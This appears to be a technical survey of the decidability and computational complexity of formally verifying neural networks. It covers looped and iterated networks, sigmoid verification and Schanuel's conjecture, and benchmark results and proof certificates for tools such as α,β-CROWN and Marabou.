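*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) notes that the first proof also assumed hard-max attention, which considers only the highest-scoring tokens. Real models use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average of all the tokens. Li and Wang's transformer attends only to tokens at fixed distances, according to *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026). That paper also constructs transformers that do some of the repeated work internally, by running the same layers several times before writing a token.

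*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) seems to contradict Li and Wang. It proves that precision errors prevent finite-precision transformers from reproducing some Turing machines on inputs of unlimited length. Even with unlimited precision, the longer the input, the less a change to one part of it affects the output. The results probably differ because of the type of attention, since a transformer that attends only at fixed distances does not average over the whole text. The paper also proves that an agent combining transformers with a separate memory can simulate any Turing machine at finite precision.

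A transformer with constant precision and a limited text window has only finitely many possible inputs, so the unlimited memory needed to run arbitrary programs has to come from outside the transformer. *Position* (2026) argues that these models' ability to run any program relies heavily on how the surrounding system manages the text.

No algorithm can therefore decide, for every such transformer and prompt, whether the model will ever write a particular word. This assumes that the model can write unlimited text and chooses each token by a fixed rule, such as always taking the most likely one. The weights in these proofs were also constructed deliberately. A trained model need not contain anything similar, and it may be possible to prove useful properties of it.

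### Unrolling a limited number of steps

If a system runs for a known number of steps, a verifier can unroll the loop into a feedforward network, and verification is decidable again. Siegelmann and Sontag note that unrolling a network of N nodes for T steps gives a circuit of size N × T.

If an ACAS Xu network, with its 300 ReLU nodes, gave advice once a second for a minute, the unrolled program would contain 18,000 ReLUs, plus the code for the aircraft's movement. In principle, that raises the number of activation patterns from 2³⁰⁰ to 2¹⁸⁰⁰⁰. A proof about this program would cover only that minute, which may be enough for an encounter between two aircraft, but not for a controller that has to keep a power station stable for years.

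Several tools, including CORA, JuliaReach and NNV, can analyse systems with a neural controller. They combine methods for analysing neural networks with older ones for analysing the movement of physical systems.

### Finite memory

All of these undecidability results need unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about 12 base-4 digits, so Siegelmann and Sontag's encoding could store only about 12 cells in each number. Removing a digit also multiplies any error by four, so an error of 2⁻²⁵ grows to ½ after 12 removals. The counters in Schilling and Zimmermann's construction would stop at 2²⁴, where adding 1 no longer changes the value.

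Suppose an iterated network's whole state consists of four 32-bit numbers, and the same code runs at every step. The network has at most 2¹²⁸ states (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), so after that many steps it must have repeated a state, and from then on it repeats the same sequence of states. Running it for 2¹²⁸ steps from every permitted starting state would therefore show whether it ever becomes unsafe. This needs little memory, since a program only stores the current state, the starting state and a step counter, so the problem is in PSPACE.

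The question is decidable in principle, but deciding it by enumeration would take far too long. At a billion steps per second, 2¹²⁸ steps take about 10²² years. A language model with 100,000 possible tokens and a window of a million tokens has 10^5,000,000 possible full windows.

Finite precision can also change the answer. Consider this network with one input:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

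Over the real numbers, f(1/3) = 2/3 and f(2/3) = 2/3, so a loop that starts at 1/3 never reaches 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1/3 rounds to 11,184,811/2²⁵. Each step cancels one factor of 2 from the denominator, so the network reaches 1/2 after 24 steps, 1 after 25 and 0 after 26. The initial error is about 0.00000001, but it doubles at every step. Such an error is usually negligible when the network runs once, but when it runs in a loop, a property proved over the real numbers can be false of the code.

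### Invariants

Some unbounded loops have a short proof that requires neither unrolling nor enumeration. As in Hoare logic, the proof uses an invariant. For an iterated network, this is a set of states with three properties:

- It contains every starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- Running the network once on any state in the set gives another state in the set.

If all three properties hold, the network stays safe forever. The third concerns only a single run, so an ordinary verifier for feedforward networks can check it.

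In the two-counter example, one such invariant is that `line` lies between 0 and 1 and c1 is 0. The set of states that satisfy it includes the starting state (0, 0, 0) but no state at line 2. For every state in this set, including those with fractional line numbers, a0 equals 1 − `line`, and a1 and z both equal `line`. The new line number is therefore 1 − `line`, which also lies between 0 and 1, and c1 stays 0. This proves that the machine never stops, even though c0 grows forever and no state repeats.

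A verifier can also combine invariants with unrolling. If every run is back in the starting region after ten steps, and none of those steps is unsafe, the same holds for the next ten steps and all later ones. A controller that returns a system to its normal range might satisfy this condition.

The hard part is finding an invariant. Some safe networks have no invariant that can be written as a finite list of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". If every safe network had one, an algorithm could decide reachability by searching for an unsafe run and such an invariant in parallel, but reachability is undecidable for networks run repeatedly.

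Restricting the network may make verification easier. The simulation by Bournez and colleagues depends on multiplying a number by 4 to bring the next digit to the front. A network that never increases the distance between two inputs cannot do this. Bournez and colleagues believe that reachability within a limited number of steps is easier for such networks, but leave the question open.

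## Whether smooth activation functions keep verification decidable

An algorithm can verify any ReLU network that runs once, even over the exact real numbers. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can do the same for every sigmoid network, because the formula for such a network contains the exponential function.

### The exponential function in the formula

A sigmoid node with weighted sum z and output h computes h = e^z/(1 + e^z). To put this into a formula, Bollig removes the fraction:

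h·(1 + e^z) = e^z.

For tanh, the corresponding equation is h·(e^(2z) + 1) = e^(2z) − 1. Linear real arithmetic has neither the exponential function nor products of two unknowns. Alfred Tarski proved in 1951 that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison, so only the exponential function puts decidability in doubt.

It might seem enough to compute the exponentials very precisely. Consider this small network:

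```
def pair(x):
    return sigmoid(x) + sigmoid(-x)
```

Suppose a network adds the outputs of two sigmoid nodes, σ(x) and σ(−x), and the sum must never exceed 1. For x = 1, the nodes return 0.7310585… and 0.2689414…, and the sum is 1 to as many digits as we compute. If the sum were slightly above 1, we would eventually find out by computing more digits, but we can never prove this way that it is exactly 1. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) describes the same difficulty for classifiers. Even for one fixed input, it may be impossible to tell which of two scores is larger, because the scores need not be fractions or roots of polynomials with integer coefficients.

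Algebra settles the question for `pair`. If t stands for e^x, the output is t/(1 + t) + 1/(1 + t), which is 1. A similar substitution works for any network with a single hidden layer of sigmoid nodes, as long as the precondition mentions only inputs and the postcondition only outputs. With weights of ½ and ⅓, for example, setting t = e^(x/6) gives e^(x/2) = t³ and e^(x/3) = t². The substitution removes the exponentials of unknowns and leaves a question about polynomials. Biases and input limits add fixed powers of e, which are manageable because e is not a root of any polynomial with rational coefficients. Isac, Zohar and colleagues cite an earlier proof that verification is decidable for sigmoidal networks with one hidden layer in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023). With a second hidden layer, the exponents contain exponentials, and the substitution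 no longer removes them.

### Tarski's exponential function problem

Tarski also asked whether the 1951 result still holds if statements may contain e^x, that is, whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison, e^x and the usual logical words, including "for every" and "there is". This is known as Tarski's exponential function problem.

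Statements about real numbers become undecidable in general if we also allow the sine function and π. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number, so these statements can express whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, which no algorithm can decide in general.

The exponential function can't be used to define the whole numbers in this way. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) recounts Alex Wilkie's 1996 theorem, which implies that any set of real numbers definable with e^x, addition, multiplication and comparison consists of finitely many intervals and single points. This rules out the usual proof of undecidability, but it doesn't provide a decision algorithm.

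The same question arises for loop-free programs with real inputs, whose decidability depends on the operations they may use:

| Operations | Is verification decidable? |
|---|---|
| Weighted sums and comparisons | Yes |
| The same, plus multiplication | Yes |
| The same, plus e^x | Unknown |
| The same, plus sine and π | No |

None of these programs has a loop, so control flow cannot explain the differences between them. Verifying iterated ReLU networks, by contrast, is undecidable only because of the loop, since their arithmetic is as simple as in the first row.

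Smoothness is not quite the dividing line either. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), is curved but needs only division and an absolute value, so it belongs in the second row. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity* (2026) shows that ordinary arithmetic is enough to define SoftSign, and e^x is enough for tanh and two newer functions, SwiGLU and Mish. Networks with any of these therefore fit within the third row.

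### Schanuel's conjecture

The best reason to expect a positive answer to Tarski's question is a conjecture by the mathematician Stephen Schanuel, first published in 1966. Take n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, and suppose that no weighted sum of them with rational weights is zero unless all the weights are zero. The conjecture states that among the 2n numbers

z₁, …, zₙ, e^(z₁), …, e^(zₙ)

at least n are algebraically independent, which means that they satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients except a trivial one such as 0 = 0.

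For example, if the zᵢ are 1 and e, the four numbers are 1, e, e again, and e^e. Since 1 is rational, the conjecture implies that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects e and e^e. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (Kojelis and Lutz, 2026) notes that the nineteenth-century Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem already covers the case in which every zᵢ is a root of a polynomial with rational coefficients. The number e is not such a root, so the theorem does not cover e^e. Networks with two hidden layers routinely produce this kind of number. If a sigmoid node receives 1 and passes its output to another sigmoid node, the result contains e raised to the power e/(1 + e).

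Roughly speaking, the conjecture implies that whenever two expressions with exponentials are equal, there is an algebraic reason for it, as there was for `pair`. An algorithm may then be able to find that reason instead of computing digits forever.

In 1996, Angus Macintyre and Wilkie proved that if Schanuel's conjecture is true for real numbers, an algorithm can tell whether a polynomial equation in x₁, …, xₙ and e^(x₁), …, e^(xₙ) has a real solution. They showed that such an algorithm is enough to decide every statement in Tarski's problem. They also proved that decidability is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture, so Tarski's question could have a positive answer even if the full conjecture is false.

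Berarducci and Gallinaro give a new proof, which leads to an algorithm that is easy to describe. They start from a list of axioms:

- The usual rules for adding, multiplying and ordering numbers hold.
- Every non-empty set that a formula can define has a least upper bound, if it has an upper bound at all.
- The exponential function is its own derivative, and its value at 0 is 1.

If Schanuel's conjecture is true for real numbers, these axioms prove or refute every statement in Tarski's problem. An algorithm can then decide any such statement by searching for a proof of it and a proof of its negation in parallel until it finds one. Anyone can run this search today, and any answer it gives will be correct because the real numbers satisfy the axioms. The conjecture is needed only to guarantee that the search always ends.

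Schanuel's conjecture and the decidability of real arithmetic with e^x were both still open problems in autumn 2026. Kojelis and Lutz (October 2026) call Schanuel's conjecture a famous unsolved problem and note that verifying sigmoid networks is decidable if it holds. *Counting Bessel zeros and applications* (October 2026) assumes the conjecture to obtain some of its results in number theory. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) lists the decidability of real arithmetic with e^x as a conjecture.

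### Why verification is as hard as Tarski's problem

An algorithm for Tarski's problem would verify sigmoid networks, though an easier method might exist. Isac and colleagues show that for networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, which is ln(ReLU(x) + 1), verification is decidable exactly when Tarski's problem has a positive answer. Their specifications are linear inequalities about inputs and outputs, joined by "and", "or" and "not".

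#### From a network to a statement

Their example network has three inputs between 0 and 1. It computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₃), passes h₁ − h₂ through a sigmoid node to get s, and returns y = 4s. Can y lie between 1 and 2? The corresponding statement is that there are numbers x₁, x₂, x₃, h₁, h₂, s and y such that:

- x₁, x₂ and x₃ lie between 0 and 1;
- h₁ and h₂ satisfy the usual two-case formulas for ReLU;
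- s·(e^(h₁ − h₂) + 1) = e^(h₁ − h₂);
- y = 4s and 1 ≤ y ≤ 2.

The statement is true because setting all three inputs to 0 gives s = ½ and y = 2. The same translation works for any network with these activation functions.

#### From a statement to a network

The other direction has to express e^x and multiplication using only activation functions and linear constraints. The sigmoid almost gives e^x directly, because

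e^x = σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)),

where σ is the sigmoid function. But this formula contains a division, which linear constraints can't express.

Isac and colleagues therefore build the natural logarithm first. For x ≥ 1, it is simply NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, they use inverse functions. A network can't compute the inverse of the sigmoid, but a query can ask for a number a such that σ(a) = x, and the only such number is σ⁻¹(x). Then

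σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x)
= [ln x − ln(1 − x)] − [ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)] + ln(1 + x)
= ln x.

For x = ½, the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, which add up to −0.6931, the logarithm of ½.

Since y = e^x means the same as x = ln y, the constraints for the logarithm also define the exponential function. A query can then multiply two positive numbers by adding their logarithms and taking the exponential of the sum. Multiplying negative numbers takes a few extra cases.

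A gap remains because a verification query is only about whether suitable numbers exist, while Tarski's statements can combine "for every" and "there is". Wilkie proved that every formula with e^x is equivalent to one that uses only "there is", but Isac and colleagues know of no general method for finding it. They use e^(1/(1 + x²)) instead of e^x. Macintyre and Wilkie had given a method for converting formulas with this function to ones that use only "there is", and had shown that deciding those formulas is enough to solve Tarski's full problem.

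The construction depends on NLReLU, which few networks use, and Isac and colleagues hope to remove it. The sigmoid may already be enough. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x²) = 2σ⁻¹(x) − σ⁻¹((1 + x)/2),

because both sides equal ln(x²/(1 − x²)). Three sigmoid nodes and some linear constraints can therefore force one number to be the square of another. Squares give products, since 4ab = (a + b)² − (a − b)². A query can represent numbers outside this range as fractions, and the formula for e^x above is already a fraction.

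These results hold even for networks with a single hidden layer if the specification may require one node's input to equal another node's output. The decidable case with one hidden layer excludes such requirements because its specifications constrain inputs and outputs separately. Whether a verification algorithm exists can therefore depend on the specification as well as the network.

### Turning linear specifications into reachability

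Isac and colleagues also prove that a network can absorb a complicated specification. Given a network and a combination of linear inequalities about its outputs, they build a slightly larger network with one output, which can be at least 0 exactly when the original network can satisfy the combination. The construction adds only a constant number of nodes for each part of the specification:

- For an inequality such as y₁ ≥ y₂, a node computes p = y₁ − y₂, which is at least 0 exactly when the inequality holds.
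- To join two conditions with values p and q by "and", the network computes −ReLU(−p) − ReLU(−q). This is 0 if both values are at least 0, and negative otherwise.
- To negate a condition with value p, the network computes −p − ε, where ε is an extra input between 0 and 1 that may not be 0. If p is negative, a small enough ε makes the result at least 0.

An "or" can be rewritten with "and" and "not". For the requirement that y₁ > 0 and y₁ ≥ y₂, the new output is

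−ReLU(ε − y₁) − ReLU(y₂ − y₁).

If the original outputs are 0.3 and 0.1, then ε = 0.2 gives 0, so the requirement holds. If they are 0 and −1, the new output is −ε, which can come as close to 0 as we like but never reaches it. The requirement then fails, as it should, because 0 is not greater than 0.

This reduction works for ReLU and sigmoid networks, and it lets a tool that handles only reachability check any linear specification. It doesn't make the exact problem decidable for sigmoid networks, because reachability is just as hard for them. However, it provides a single number to which a verifier can apply a tolerance.

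### Verification with a tolerance

The trouble with `pair` was that its output lies exactly on the limit. A verifier that may be slightly wrong near the limit avoids this trouble. Bournez and colleagues define robust verification for a network, a convex region of permitted inputs, a convex region of unsafe outputs and a tolerance δ > 0. (This tolerance applies to the outputs and is separate from the robustness of a classifier to small input changes.) The verifier must answer:

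- **yes**, if some permitted input gives an output within δ of the unsafe region;
- **no**, if every permitted input gives an output more than 2δ away from the unsafe region.

The definition assumes that one of these cases applies. If the closest output is, say, 1.5δ away, either answer is acceptable.

Approximate arithmetic is sufficient because of the gap between δ and 2δ. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the verifier computes distances with an error of at most 0.0025. In a "yes" case, some computed distance is at most 0.0125. In a "no" case, every computed distance is greater than 0.0175. The verifier can compare the distances with 0.015, so it never has to decide whether two numbers are exactly equal. If the input region is bounded, the verifier only has to try finitely many inputs, because the network's slope has a known limit and so nearby inputs give nearby outputs. Robust verification is therefore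 decidable whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is true.

A "no" from such a verifier proves safety, because it rules out any output within δ of the unsafe region, but a "yes" may be a false alarm. The verifier is therefore sound but incomplete, since it may fail to prove a property that holds by a margin of 2δ or less. A smaller δ reduces such failures, but no δ is small enough for `pair`, because its margin is zero. Tolerance also removes the difference between "greater than" and "at least". In the reachability example with outputs 0 and −1, a verifier that accepts any value down to −0.01 can choose ε = 0.01 and report that the requirement holds.

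Exact verification of smooth networks therefore remains an open problem only because of borderline cases, where a property holds with a margin of exactly zero. If a property holds by some positive margin on a bounded region, running the robust verifier with δ = 1, ½, ¼ and so on will eventually prove it. Training is unlikely to produce a borderline case by accident, although someone could build one deliberately.

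#### The cost that remains

Allowing a tolerance makes verification decidable again, but it remains computationally hard. Isac and colleagues cite a 2018 result that reachability with a tolerance is NP-complete for activation functions with a limited slope, such as ReLU and sigmoid. In November 2026, Bournez and colleagues proved that robust verification is NP-complete even for networks with at most six nodes per hidden layer.

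Their theorem covers any activation function that meets three conditions:

- It is continuous and not a polynomial.
- At some point it has a non-zero slope, and the slope changes continuously around that point.
- A computer can calculate its values, and a limit on its slope over any bounded interval, in polynomial time.

The theorem covers sigmoid, tanh, GELU, Swish, ELU, softplus and arctan, as well as ReLU, but not softmax or the attention mechanism in language models.

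Bournez and colleagues show that the problem is in NP by using an input as the certificate, as in the finite-precision case. A limited number of digits is enough because the tolerance allows for rounding error.

The NP-hardness proof starts from the paper's ReLU networks with four nodes per layer and approximates them with smooth nodes. Four nodes in each layer can carry the current values forward because a smooth curve looks almost straight close up. For the sigmoid σ, 4·(σ(hx) − ½)/h is close to x when h is small; with h = 0.01 and x = 1, it is about 0.99999. Two more nodes per layer, over several layers, approximate a ReLU. The total error stays below a quarter of the original tolerance, so the smooth network gives the same yes-or-no answer as the ReLU network.

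The result also holds for networks that run repeatedly, if the limit on the number of runs is written in unary. With a binary limit, errors can grow so much that the calculation would need doubly exponential precision. The complexity of that case is open.

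## Whether exponential worst cases prevent verification in practice

Verifying a feedforward network is NP-complete under most of the assumptions discussed so far, so a complete verifier probably needs exponential time on some networks. We can't infer from this how long verification takes on the networks engineers want to verify. Most network verifiers use methods from program analysis, and they differ mainly in how they avoid checking a program's paths one by one.

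### Covering all paths at once

Abstract interpretation runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. At an if-statement, it follows both branches and merges the results into one set that contains both. The work therefore grows with the length of the code instead of the number of paths. In a program with an unbounded loop, the analysis also needs a rule that stops the sets from growing forever, but a feedforward network has no such loop.

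The simplest sets are intervals. Take Bollig's maximum network with both inputs between 0 and 1:

| Node | Weighted sum | Range of the sum | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x₁ − x₂ | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| h2 | x₂ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| h3 | −x₂ | −1 to 0 | 0 |

The output is h1 + h2 − h3, so the analysis bounds it between 0 and 2, but the true range is 0 to 1. The upper bound is too high because h1 reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0 and h2 reaches 1 only when x₂ is 1, and intervals don't represent this connection.

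We can recover the true range if we split the inputs on the sign of x₁ − x₂ and then substitute formulas instead of ranges:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h1 = x₁ − x₂. The output is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h1 = 0. The output is x₂, which also lies between 0 and 1.

The split alone would not lower the upper bound of 2, because the intervals for h1 and h2 still both reach 1 when x₁ ≥ x₂.

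Some tools use sets that preserve some of the dependencies between nodes' values. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, uses zonotopes, in which several values can depend on the same unknowns. Abstract interpretation is sound because its sets contain every value that can occur, but it is incomplete because the sets may also contain values that cannot occur.

### Splitting only when necessary

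Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, is an SMT solver. Such solvers (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") handle formulas that combine logical choices with arithmetic. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, describe the general procedure:

1. Leave out the ReLU conditions and solve the linear program that remains. If it has no solution, the property holds.
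2. If it has a solution, check whether the solution also satisfies the ReLU conditions. If it does, it is a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, choose a ReLU and create two new problems, one in which it is on and one in which it is off. Repeat the procedure for each.

Reluplex also tries to repair a violated ReLU condition by adjusting the values, and splits only if the repairs keep failing.

Suppose we ask whether the maximum network's output can reach 1.1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The ranges in the table show that h2 equals x₂ and h3 equals 0. The linear program might return x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and h1 = 0.1, which gives an output of 1.1. But h1 should be ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, so the solver splits on h1. If h1 is on, the output is x₁, and if it is off, the output is x₂. Neither can reach 1.1, so the solver has proved that the output stays below 1.1 using three linear programs, where checking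 every activation pattern would take eight.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, adds better rules for choosing splits and for narrowing the range of each node. Both tools are sound and complete for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, because every split fixes one more ReLU, so the process must end. In the worst case, they still have to split on every ReLU.

### Branch and bound with linear bounds

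Manino and colleagues think the most effective current approach is branch and bound with adjustable linear bounds. A team led from the University of Illinois develops the leading example, α,β-CROWN.

A linear bound replaces the bent graph of a ReLU with a straight line above it and another below it. In the maximum network, the weighted sum of h1 lies between −1 and 1, and over this range h1 is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The output is therefore at most

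(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

This bound is tighter than the interval bound of 2, and it required no split. If the output must never exceed 1.5, the proof is finished. If the limit is 1, the verifier splits on h1 and computes a new bound of exactly 1 for each half, so it can discard both. In a larger network, each discarded part may contain an enormous number of activation patterns.

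The α and β in the tool's name refer to numbers that it adjusts to improve the bounds. Suppose x₁ lies between 0 and 1, x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1, and we want a lower bound on the output:

- **α:** Any line through zero with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU. This gives h1 ≥ α(x₁ − x₂), so the output is at least αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂. With α = 1 this guarantees only 0, but with α = 0 it guarantees 0.5, which is the best possible bound.
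- **β:** After a split, the verifier can also use the condition that defines each half. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is x₁, and the input range alone guarantees only 0. Subtracting β(x₁ − x₂) can't increase the value if β is at least 0, so the output is at least x₁ − β(x₁ − x₂). With β = 1, this is x₂, which is at least 0.5.

A graphics processor can do these calculations for many parts of the problem at once.

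| Method | How it deals with the paths | Sound | Complete for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals and zonotopes | Merges them into one set | yes | no |
| Linear bounds without splits | Covers them all with one formula | yes | no |
| Reluplex and Marabou | Splits when a proposed solution violates a ReLU condition | yes | yes |
| α,β-CROWN | Splits, and discards every part that its bounds prove safe | yes | yes |

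The table assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited time. Rounding can make any of these tools unsound unless the tool accounts for it, and a complete verifier that runs out of time gives no answer.

### What the tools can solve

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster because of better methods and, in part, faster hardware. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 combinations of network and property. Three tools solved all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. PyRAT took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 combinations.

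*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems in the regular track, more than any other tool. In 2026, the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 and contained 3,373 problems, of which α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 (94%). It ran on a single rented machine with one graphics processor.

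The results vary widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes | 100% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
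| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 8 minutes | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |

Without the sentence classifiers, which make up almost a third of all the problems, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91%. The 94% is also not an estimate for networks in general. The teams that enter tools vote on which benchmarks belong in the regular track, which could favour benchmarks that suit their methods. But several image benchmarks exclude properties that a simple verifier could already prove.

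The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is about 1,800 times as large as the largest of the small vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the VGG-16 problems. Some VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs little room to switch. The transformers contain attention layers, whose curved functions are harder to bound with straight lines. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign networks, and all 36 problems that α,β-CROWN solved there had counterexamples.

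Language models are far larger than any of these networks. By 2025, some with public weights had about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the largest of the small vision transformers. Those transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. In the sentence benchmark, a language model converts each sentence into a vector, but the tools verify only the small classifier that receives the vector. These results give no evidence that today's complete verifiers could handle a full-sized language model.

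### Wrong answers

A verifier is itself a complicated program and may give wrong answers. The 2025 organisers scored the results twice, because the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The tools had 62 incorrect answers in total when the organisers accepted only exact violations, and 495 when they also accepted inputs that missed a violation by up to 0.000001. SobolBox accounted for 437 of the 495. It searches for violations and may answer "proved" when it finds none, so it isn't sound even in theory. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect answers under either rule.

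In 2026, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, PyRAT gave none, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94. A new tool called Agate gave 955, after a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. These totals include both invalid counterexamples and false proofs.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but the scores can't establish this because the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, leaving little chance of catching a false proof. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

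Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, solved 3,108 problems with no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. As AI makes complicated verifiers quicker to write, independent checks of their answers become more useful.

### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

Running the network on a counterexample reported by a verifier is enough to check it, but running the network is not enough to check a claim that no counterexample exists. The most direct solution would be to prove the verifier correct, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as close to infeasible for a mature tool. The verifier can instead output a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

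These certificates rely on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. If a list of inequalities has no solution, we can always multiply them by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives a small example with two unknowns:

- z₁ ≤ 1/4
- z₂ ≤ 1/4
- −z₁ − z₂ ≤ −7/12

Multiplying each line by 1 and adding the results gives 0 ≤ −1/12, which is false. The certificate is the list of multipliers (1, 1, 1). Finding the right multipliers may take a long calculation, but anyone can check them with a few multiplications and additions.

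A list of multipliers certifies that a single linear program has no solution. For a ReLU network, the certificate is a tree that records the verifier's splits, with a contradiction at the end of every branch. Isac and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and returns y = ReLU(−2v₁). They ask whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5 when x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1.

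| Branch | Contradiction |
|---|---|
| First ReLU off | x₁ − x₂ would have to be at most 0, but it is at least 1 |
| First ReLU on, second off | y would be 0, but it has to be at least 0.25 |
| Both ReLUs on | −2(x₁ − x₂) would have to be at least 0, but it is at most −2 |

The branches cover every case, so the answer is no. The checker confirms that the tree covers every case and that each contradiction is valid. It doesn't need a method for choosing splits, and it avoids division, which reduces the risk of rounding errors.

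Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou and tested it on 180 ACAS Xu problems. Marabou reported that 113 of the properties hold. The certificates for these had more than 1.46 million branches, of which the checker rejected only 77. A slower but more precise solver confirmed that all 77 cases were impossible, so Marabou's conclusions were right despite the flawed certificates. Producing the certificates increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the original problem. However, the researchers had to turn off some of Marabou's methods for narrowing ranges, and the certificates did not cover how the problem was prepared before the search.

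Their checker was an ordinary program that users had to trust. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, later researchers built the first certified checker, one that has itself been formally proved correct. Users therefore have to trust far less code. The certificate still applies to a network over the real numbers, so it does not cover rounding in the running code.

Certificates also can't avoid the exponential worst case, because if every safe network had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) therefore looks for ways to shrink certificates. *PICID* (2025) also uses the contradictions to guide the search, since the reason one branch fails can rule out others. The competition doesn't yet require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a long-term goal.

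### Why many networks are easier than the worst case

A verifier may need far fewer splits than the network has ReLUs. In the maximum network with inputs between 0 and 1, h2 always outputs its input unchanged and h3 always outputs 0. Researchers call such nodes stable. Only h1 is unstable, so two cases are enough, although the network has three ReLUs. With k unstable nodes, there are at most 2ᵏ cases, and a verifier with good bounds can settle many of them together.

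The certificates for ACAS Xu, for example, averaged about 13,000 branches each, compared with up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns per network.

Some problems need no splits. The organisers of the 2026 competition included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, that looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It solved 1,551 problems, or 46% of the total, but most of these had counterexamples. It proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, so most of the proofs still need splitting.

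Small networks can be easy to verify even when they are built from the NP-hardness argument. One benchmark encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved every one. But ordinary SAT solvers can solve random formulas of this size quickly, so the result is weak evidence about much larger ones.

Difficulty also depends on how the network is written. Suppose a node's value z always lies between 1 and 3, so that the node is stable. We can replace it with

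2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which always equals z but contains two unstable nodes. A tool called ReluSplitter makes changes of this kind to create harder benchmarks without changing what the network computes. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems in the ReluSplitter benchmark, but PyRAT solved only 94.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. One method computes interval bounds during training and penalises the network when these bounds allow a wrong answer. This favours weights for which even simple bounds are fairly tight.

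Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, tested six image classifiers trained with a method of this type. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

| Data set and largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Proved correct and robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
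| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

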